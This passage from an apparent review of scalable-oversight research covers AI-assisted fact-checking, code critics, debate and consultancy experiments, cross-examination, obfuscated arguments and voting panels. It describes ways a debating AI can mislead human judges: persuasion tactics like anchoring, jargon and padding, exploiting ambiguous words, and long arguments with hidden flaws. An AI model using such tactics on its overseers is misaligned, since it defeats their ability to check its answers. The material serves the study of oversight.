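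The 89.3% and 91.3% figures come from different raters, so the quotations may not explain the whole rise. The people without help were new to the task, while many of those with quotations had practised. In a later round with practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, a negligible difference. Practice therefore probably accounts for much of the earlier rise, although the later round also had fewer votes per sentence, which may have lowered both scores.

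By then, the full report had begun to make raters less accurate. Practised raters without help were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, compared with 70.0% for those who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves and so gained less from the AI's searches, while a wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a right answer. The experiment did not test this explanation, and people who kept coming back may also have been better raters from the start.

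Developers who find a helpful form of assistance would therefore have to keep testing it as their raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues expect this testing to become harder as AI improves, because fewer experts will be able to supply trustworthy labels to test against.

### Why combinations usually fall short of the AI

The gain from routing is unusual. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

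The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study, both of which the AI got right 73% of the time.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
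|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. For example, a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

In over 95% of the systems analysed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Routing instead keeps people away from the cases where the AI is stronger. Fact-checking all 1,918 sentences resembles the hotel-review task, and even raters with help could not match the AI on the full set, but checking only the 280 doubtful sentences is more like the bird task.

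Better AI models do not seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.35$). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

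In the 2024 analysis, explanations of the AI's advice and statements of its confidence made no detectable difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the effect of explanations may depend on whether people learn the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people received both ($g = 0.30$), although this rests on only 24 results and could be chance. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback.

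Raters seldom learn the correct answer in real oversight, but developers could train them on questions with known answers. Raters might then learn which kinds of explanation to distrust, provided the AI makes similar mistakes on practice and real questions.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If an AI's verdict makes people rely less on their own judgement, an obvious remedy is to make them form a judgement before they see it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers similar measures such as delaying the advice.

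In *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation followed it 64% of the time, and people in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time.

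| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people working without AI still did far better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, so forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. That could still be worthwhile in oversight, where a reviewer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

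The effect does not always appear. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section.

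The doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. The AI was so accurate that an independent first opinion had few mistakes to catch. The AI had received the doctor's answer along with the case, and the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. They still noticed signs in the transcripts that its analysis was leaning towards the doctor's answer. A protocol that asks people to commit first should therefore probably keep their answer from the AI until it has committed too.

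Forcing does not help people resolve a disagreement once they see it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for predicting graduate admissions that prompts people for their view of each part of an application, compares it with its own assessment, and discusses the points on which they differ. The assistant can also revise its recommendation. In an exploratory study using cases that both people and the AI found difficult, it made people's predictions more accurate and their reliance on the AI more appropriate than an assistant that only explained its recommendation.

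### AI critics

AI critics write critiques of an output and leave the verdict to the human reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, OpenAI's early critic for computer code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open only the files in a safe folder, and CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get round this restriction by giving another folder a similar name.

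On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT found more bugs than experienced programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who started from its critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was removing false alarms.

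McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The critic clearly found some real errors, but the two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have deferred to it.

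Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described OpenAI's successor, a reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. They trained it to report fewer problems and to be right more often, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

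$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F > 0,$$

where $p$ is the probability that it is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the harm from a false alarm. If a real bug would cost an hour, checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, the reviewer should speak up whenever $p$ is above about 21%. If the bug could cause a disaster, it should do so at a much lower probability. For the automated checks used in training, where no engineer has to read the comments, Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes.

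Inside OpenAI, engineers change their code after 52.7% of the AI code reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, though an engineer can also change code because of a wrong one. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when a second AI privately warned people about manipulation. The warnings more than halved a manipulative assistant's success, but they also made people reject some good advice from honest assistants. Trębacz and colleagues are more worried that a team will take the absence of comments as proof that its code is safe. An AI reviewer trained to avoid false alarms will sometimes not report a real bug, and an engineer who relies on it then has no comment to check.

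## Debates judged by one person

A judge who relies on a single AI reviewer may never hear about a problem the reviewer misses, but in a debate, a judge who starts with a mistaken belief will at least hear the case against it. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether hearing that case changes the judge's mind, and whether people also give up correct beliefs after a debate.

### Debates about a hidden text

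In the earliest experiments, from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges hard reading-comprehension questions along with debates that lasted one turn in one experiment and two in another. The debates did not make the judges more accurate, as Carro and colleagues recount.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, reported a benefit from debate when the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When AI systems argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a clear difference. The AI debaters used then quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition. They were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made consultancy less misleading.

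AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text from the judges, but this time judges were more accurate with debates between AI systems than with consultancy. This held both when judges read a finished transcript ($p = 0.001$) and when they could ask questions ($p = 0.048$), although asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. Judges were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

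Debates about a hidden text are easier to judge in one respect. Judges know almost nothing about the story at the start, so nearly any true quotation helps them. Some of these experiments also let debaters cite quotations that the system had verified, so judges could trust that the quotations were real and only had to weigh them. An AI that knows more law or biology than its judge often has no such document to quote from.

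Judges also differed a great deal in accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the two best judges were right about all 36 human debates they judged between them. Judges with the average accuracy of 84% would get all 36 right only about once in 500 attempts, so some of the difference is probably skill. This would fit the conjecture that debate needs judges above some threshold of ability, though it doesn't show where the threshold is.

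### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already held firm views. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream opinions about it and 34 sceptics, and drew on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim compared homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent about 11 minutes on it with GPT-4o, either in a three-round debate or in a consultancy, where the AI argued for a single answer, which was wrong in about half the cases. In both formats, judges could ask questions and the AI could cite reference sources.

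| Judges' accuracy | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views, largely because consultancy made them worse at judging. Among sceptics, the lead was under five points and could be due to chance.

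The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic made little difference to whether they judged these claims correctly. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of stubborn false beliefs than its recruitment suggests. The judges' confidence in each answer is more informative. Debate corrected 62% of judges who were wrong and unsure, but only 33% of those who were wrong and more than 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident group, though the difference from debate could again be chance.

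Judges had a better sense of how much they knew after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%.

### People who start out wrong

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with judges who start out wrong. They picked ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror molecules, which are reversed copies of the molecules in living things. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement. The false statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody had built one that reliably flies faster than sound. They also wrote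 ten narrower pairs per topic. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

The participants, recruited online, agreed not to look anything up. They first chose between the general statements, which showed the researchers their existing beliefs. About half held the false belief. They then chose between two narrower statements and gave their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. Another group questioned a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that argued for an assigned statement.

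| Judges' accuracy | General belief true | General belief false | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy did not improve it. Yet people's average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than after debate (from 58% to 68%).

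### What 57.6% means

Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time on average. The judges got 53 of 92 answers right (57.6%), but guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven, so the final score doesn't rule it out. The changes of answer are better evidence that the judges weren't just guessing. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. That is 35% of those who started wrong and 11% of those who started right, whereas the two rates would have been about the same if people had guessed again. The improvement is statistically significant ($p = 0.028$ after correcting for the number of tests).

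The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the gap between the final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) could easily be chance in groups of this size.

An accuracy of 57.6% is poor for a training signal. Developers would reward the wrong answer in 42% of cases, and some of these errors would be systematic, because judges who held the false general belief still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one after the debate. Keeping only the confident verdicts helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before joining a group discussion. Overall, the judges were right 61% of the time, and the 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. In the 2024 experiment with a hidden text, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left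 about two-thirds of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%.

Accuracy may have been so much lower than with a hidden text because these judges could check claims only against what they already knew. Irving and Askell had asked that judges in such experiments have some facts they can check. In the debate about American policy, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check either statement. Claude Opus 4.5 had to defend claims it had presumably learned were false, so it may have been a less convincing liar than a model trained to win.

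Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After the debate on American policy, for example, a judge might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed should find this easier. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, nearly the same as on the questions debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but it was not significantly better than chance. The true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The questions asked before and after the debate were also different, so the later ones may have been easier.

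### Correcting mistakes and avoiding new ones

Accuracy can rise because more of the judges who were wrong are corrected or because fewer of those who were right are misled. The published totals from both experiments are enough to calculate how often judges were corrected and how often they were misled.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
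| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more mistaken judges than a single AI that was wrong half the time did, but it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right. An opponent seems most useful for stopping a persuasive AI from talking people out of what they know.

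The COVID-19 results show why consultancy did so badly. Consultants who were right changed the minds of 75% of the judges who started out wrong, while consultants who were wrong changed the minds of 51% of those who started out right. Even without an opponent, then, consultants were more persuasive when they were right. But more judges started out right than wrong, so wrong consultants had more people to mislead.

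Open consultancy, where the AI picks its own answer, would probably be harder for debate to beat. If judges had responded to an AI's own answers as they did to the assigned answers in Rahman and colleagues' study, an AI that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led them to higher accuracy than debate did. Many current models would probably be right that often. The AI models that Carro and colleagues also tried as judges got about 80% of the technical questions right before seeing any debate.

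Debate looks better if the aim is to catch errors. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges accepted a single AI's wrong answer 63% of the time and rejected its right answer 16% of the time. After a debate, they chose the wrong side 30% of the time. If that rate is the same whichever side is right, debate would let through about half as many of an AI's wrong answers but reject nearly twice as many of its right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

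Having an opponent does not cancel out the effect of differences in style. Liu and colleagues tried four tactics in debates about detective stories: anchoring the judge on early information, faulty logic, jargon and padding. Each tactic gave the side using it an estimated advantage of 7 to 11 points, but only the combined effect was statistically clear. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so careless use of the same tactics might achieve less. But training would also keep whatever works, so the selection may be realistic in this respect.

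### Words that change their meaning

The debates in these experiments were short, and the researchers had fixed the claims in advance. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a different approach that their team at OpenAI took in late 2019. People played both debaters, and the team changed the rules whenever liars found a way to win. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little calculation but confuse most people. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

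Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Liars ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. Some framed the problem misleadingly and then made statements that were each true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar theoretical concern, that an overseer may correctly verify a claim and still be steered by how a debater framed the evidence.

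The team responded by making debaters split their arguments into short claims. One disputed claim from each round became the subject of the next, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final, narrowest dispute. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words.

Suppose a liar claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first count, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Both lists are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but the liar has counted 5 twice. A judge who looks only at the disputed count will not notice this.

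The opponent could easily explain the trick in this case. Explaining the trick was much harder in a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The liar used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when defending the increase in displacement, but the ice and the air together when defending the spill. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument, and almost every phrase in the puzzle had several reasonable meanings. Judges could not simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

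### Questioning a saved copy

The team's solution was cross-examination, which Irving later adapted for his protocol against systematic errors. In the original version, a copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent then asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument the opponent is attacking.

In the example about primes, the opponent asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says "more than 5 and up to 10", only 7 qualifies, and the opponent disputes the claim that there are two. If the copy says both ends count, the opponent accepts the two smaller claims and disputes the addition. If the copy answers inconsistently, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

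In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which most computer scientists believe is larger. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

People can't be copied as AI systems can, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes for experiments with human debaters. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round in question, make the opponent commit to a meaning, and replay from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only what Bob had seen when he made the statement. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. A correct guess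 wins the debate for Alice's team. The researchers had not tried this version. Unless a wrong guess carries a penalty, a side that expects to lose could issue a challenge and have an even chance of winning by guessing.

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but this was their impression from their own debates, not a measured comparison. UK AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters left out cross-examination, and lists reproducing the benefit with people as an open problem. Carro and colleagues did not use it either, and instead required debaters to follow one consistent line of argument, partly to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language.

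### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination works only if the honest debater knows which part of an argument to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both may know that the conclusion is false.

One of their illustrations, slightly adapted here, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. An honest debater can prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. Any such number must have a factor between 2 and its square root. A liar who says RSA-2048 is prime splits this range into a lower and an upper part, and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater would have to find the factor to know which. The debater challenges one claim, and the liar then splits that part in the same way. Suppose the liar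 always splits the range so that the factor is equally likely to be in either part. After 20 rounds, a debater who guesses each time has about one chance in a million of having picked the false claim in every round.

Barnes and Christiano think the honest side could overcome this example in a real debate by explaining that flaws in such an argument are unusually hard to find. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones. To build one, a liar picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the answer.

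The difficulty for the judge is that honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Imagine a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A liar says that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and that at least one probably is, without being able to say which. If the judge accepts this estimate and treats the steps as independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

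A false argument could have just one bad step among 100. This time the honest debater says that there is a flaw somewhere but cannot point to it. The judge hears the same complaint in both cases, and checking ten steps at random would miss the bad one nine times out of ten. To tell the arguments apart, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

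They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search for flaws, or when its conclusion would hold despite a few of them. These conditions exclude much of what experts know. A physicist may recognise the right answer from long experience, while the only step-by-step argument a layperson could follow is too long for even the physicist to check reliably.

The experiments by Rahman, Carro and their colleagues provide little evidence about this problem. A debater cannot fit a hundred-step argument into three turns of 100 words, and most of the disputes were about facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

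### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve the problem by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob wins if neither side can find a flaw, whereas in the older protocols he had to find the flaw or lose.

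In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A dishonest Alice has to object that one of these probabilities is too low, but she can do no better than chance unless she knows something about where the factor is, so her confusing argument makes her own task as hard as Bob's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using a comparable amount of computation.

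An honest Alice is at a disadvantage because Bob can say that each step of her correct 100-step argument has a 99% chance of being true. Each number is off by only one percentage point, so she gains little by disputing any of them, but together they make her conclusion look unlikely. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires stability, meaning here that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims should not much affect whether the main claim holds.

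Three independent lines of evidence, any of which would be enough, meet this requirement. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, the probability that at least one is sound is 99.9%, and lowering each chance to 85% reduces this only to 99.7%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies many tests with a piece of code, so that the code very probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each test. If Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, much as Irving's protocol for systematic errors does.

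An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The protocol still needs a person to judge the small claim at the end of each debate, so any systematic errors that person makes carry over into its results.

UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as untested and has asked researchers to try it with people. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still listed it among the theoretical work on debate and mentioned no experiment. A useful experiment would need questions that take long arguments to settle, and liars with enough practice to hide a flaw from an equally expert opponent. Using human estimators would also be difficult, because they may have to give sensible probabilities for dozens of related claims, and estimates that are a few points too low on each could make a correct argument fail.

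## Panels of judges: voting and discussion

A developer who doubts one judge's verdict can show the same debate to several people, who can either vote separately or discuss it before answering. The argument for counting votes is more than two centuries old.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority is right. Suppose $n$ judges, an odd number, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

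$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and with 101 judges this rises to 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time with seven judges and about 2% with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that such results are central to arguments that democracies tend to make good decisions, and that later theorems replace Condorcet's premises with more realistic ones.

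He assumes that judges err independently and that $p$ is the same for every question, and both assumptions cause trouble for oversight. Suppose seven housing advisers are each right 60% of the time overall, but do much worse on questions about promises that landlords made before the law changed, because they all learned the old rules.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | One adviser right | Majority of seven right |
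|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | 87% |
| Old promises | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 71% |

The vote improves overall accuracy by 11 points, the sort of gain that would persuade a developer to use it. But on questions about old promises, it reduces accuracy from one in five to almost zero. Those questions account for 40% of a single adviser's mistakes and about two-thirds of the panel's. Adding more advisers would eventually bring the panel to 80% accuracy, with all its remaining mistakes on old promises.

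Voting removes individual judges' random errors but reinforces the errors most of them share, which are also the errors that a model trained on the verdicts learns most easily. For example, a single adviser occasionally rewards the right answer about an old promise, but a panel hardly ever does, because most of its members make the same mistake.

### What correlated errors cost

Raters of AI outputs seem to share many of their mistakes. If five raters were each as accurate as Jain and colleagues' unaided fact-checkers and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 90% of the time. The actual majorities were right at most 85% of the time, presumably because some sentences were hard for nearly everyone.

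*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a formula for this effect. Each question has its own probability $q$ that a judge answers it correctly, drawn from the distribution

$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between judges' errors. When $\rho$ is close to 0, $q$ is nearly the same for every question, as Condorcet assumed. When it is close to 1, $q$ is usually near 0 or 1, so the judges are right together or wrong together. For seven judges with 60% accuracy, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the majority's accuracy from 71% to 64%. At 0.7 it is just over 60%, so the six extra judges contribute almost nothing.

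The paper tested the formula on juries whose votes all came from the same model. Correlations were between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for a weaker one. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, and those that allowed for correlation by less than one. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict.

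The best models may overlap most. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five most accurate small judge models and had them decide whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. For $K$ judges with average error rate $\epsilon$, the paper gives the variance of the vote as

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\bar\rho\,\big],$$

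where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs. By this measure, seven judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about three independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five.

These correlations come from models, and people probably differ from one another more than copies of one model do. But people are still likely to share errors when they have had the same training, searched the same websites or read the same misleading argument, which can happen in a debate because every judge on the panel reads the same two debaters.

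### Counting confident votes for more

An ordinary vote does not reflect how sure each judge is. Suppose one judge is 90% confident in answer A and two are each 55% confident in answer B. If all three are independent and their confidence is accurate, the first judge's evidence favours A by 9 to 1. The other two each favour B by about 1.22 to 1, or about 1.5 to 1 together. Combining all three judgements gives odds of about 6 to 1 for A, although B wins the vote.

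Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, studied pairs of people who had to spot a faint visual target and talked when they disagreed. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member, even without learning whether their answers were right. When one member was much worse, the pair did worse than the better member alone. The researchers could explain both results by assuming that partners tell each other how confident they are. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how sensitive each person is to the target, the model predicts that the pair's sensitivity is

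$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

In this model, two equally sensitive people are 41% more sensitive as a pair than either is alone. If one has only 30% of the other's sensitivity, the pair is 8% less sensitive than the better person, because the weaker partner's confidence gets too much weight. Consulting a partner helps only if the partner has at least 41% of one's own sensitivity. A housing lawyer who gives equal weight to a confident layperson could lose accuracy in the same way.

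UK AISI distinguishes two ways of using confidence in training. Developers could give less weight to choices a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second requires a record of each rater's performance on questions with known answers. Without that record, a rater who always reports total confidence gains influence regardless of accuracy. Panels that average scores have a similar weakness. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge model can bias the average without limit, and they propose a more robust way of combining the scores. Robust methods protect against a few bad judges, but not against a mistake shared by most of the panel.

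The evidence from human judges on confidence weighting in AI debates comes from Carro and colleagues. They took people who had judged the same debate separately, without knowing about each other, and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three.

| Panels choosing the right answer | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

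The second row compares confidence-weighted votes before and after people read the debate, so the rise of almost 20 points in accuracy ($p = 0.028$) comes from the debate, not the weighting. The effect of weighting is the difference between the rows, which is under three points, or two panels out of 72, both before and after the debate. That is too small to show that weighting helps.

Voting itself also has a modest effect. The panellists came from three experiments with 324 people in total, who were individually right 48% of the time before the debate and 59% afterwards. The panels were slightly less accurate than individuals before the debate, when most individual answers were wrong, and slightly more accurate afterwards, when most were right. Condorcet's formula predicts the direction of both differences, but the comparison is rough because the panels did not include all 324 people.

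Shared beliefs also limited the panels. In half of them, most members started with the true general belief about the topic, and in the other half most started with the false one. After the debate, weighted votes were right in 86% of the panels where most members had started with the true belief and 44% of the panels where most had started with the false one. A developer who recruited raters from a population where the false belief was common would mostly get panels where most members started with it.

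### What people gain and lose by talking

Voting cannot combine the facts that different raters know. One rater may know that the tenant's contract requires changes to be in writing, and another that the law changed in May 2026, while a third knows neither. If they vote separately, each votes without at least one of these facts. All three can use both facts if they talk first, and one may also notice that another has misread the contract.

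In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that short conversations made a crowd's estimates much more accurate. They asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then talked in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

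In this design, people discussed the questions within their groups, but the groups worked independently. A group that settled on a bad figure could not pass it on to another, so errors could still cancel when the researchers averaged the groups. A single conversation among twenty people would lose this protection. But people estimating the Eiffel Tower's height can err in either direction and bring different knowledge. Judges choosing between two answers have all read the same debate, so each may have less to contribute.

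Discussion can also fail to bring out what people know. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose between candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the facts. Fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the points in that candidate's favour. Members could have put all the facts together by talking, but groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. The three raters might likewise spend their time on the contract, which all of them have read, and never hear about the new law.

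Conformity can lead people who know the right answer to give a wrong one. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. They gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. Legal advice is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so a rater has more reason to think that the others know better. Deferring to them can be sensible for the individual, but it makes the panel's votes less independent.

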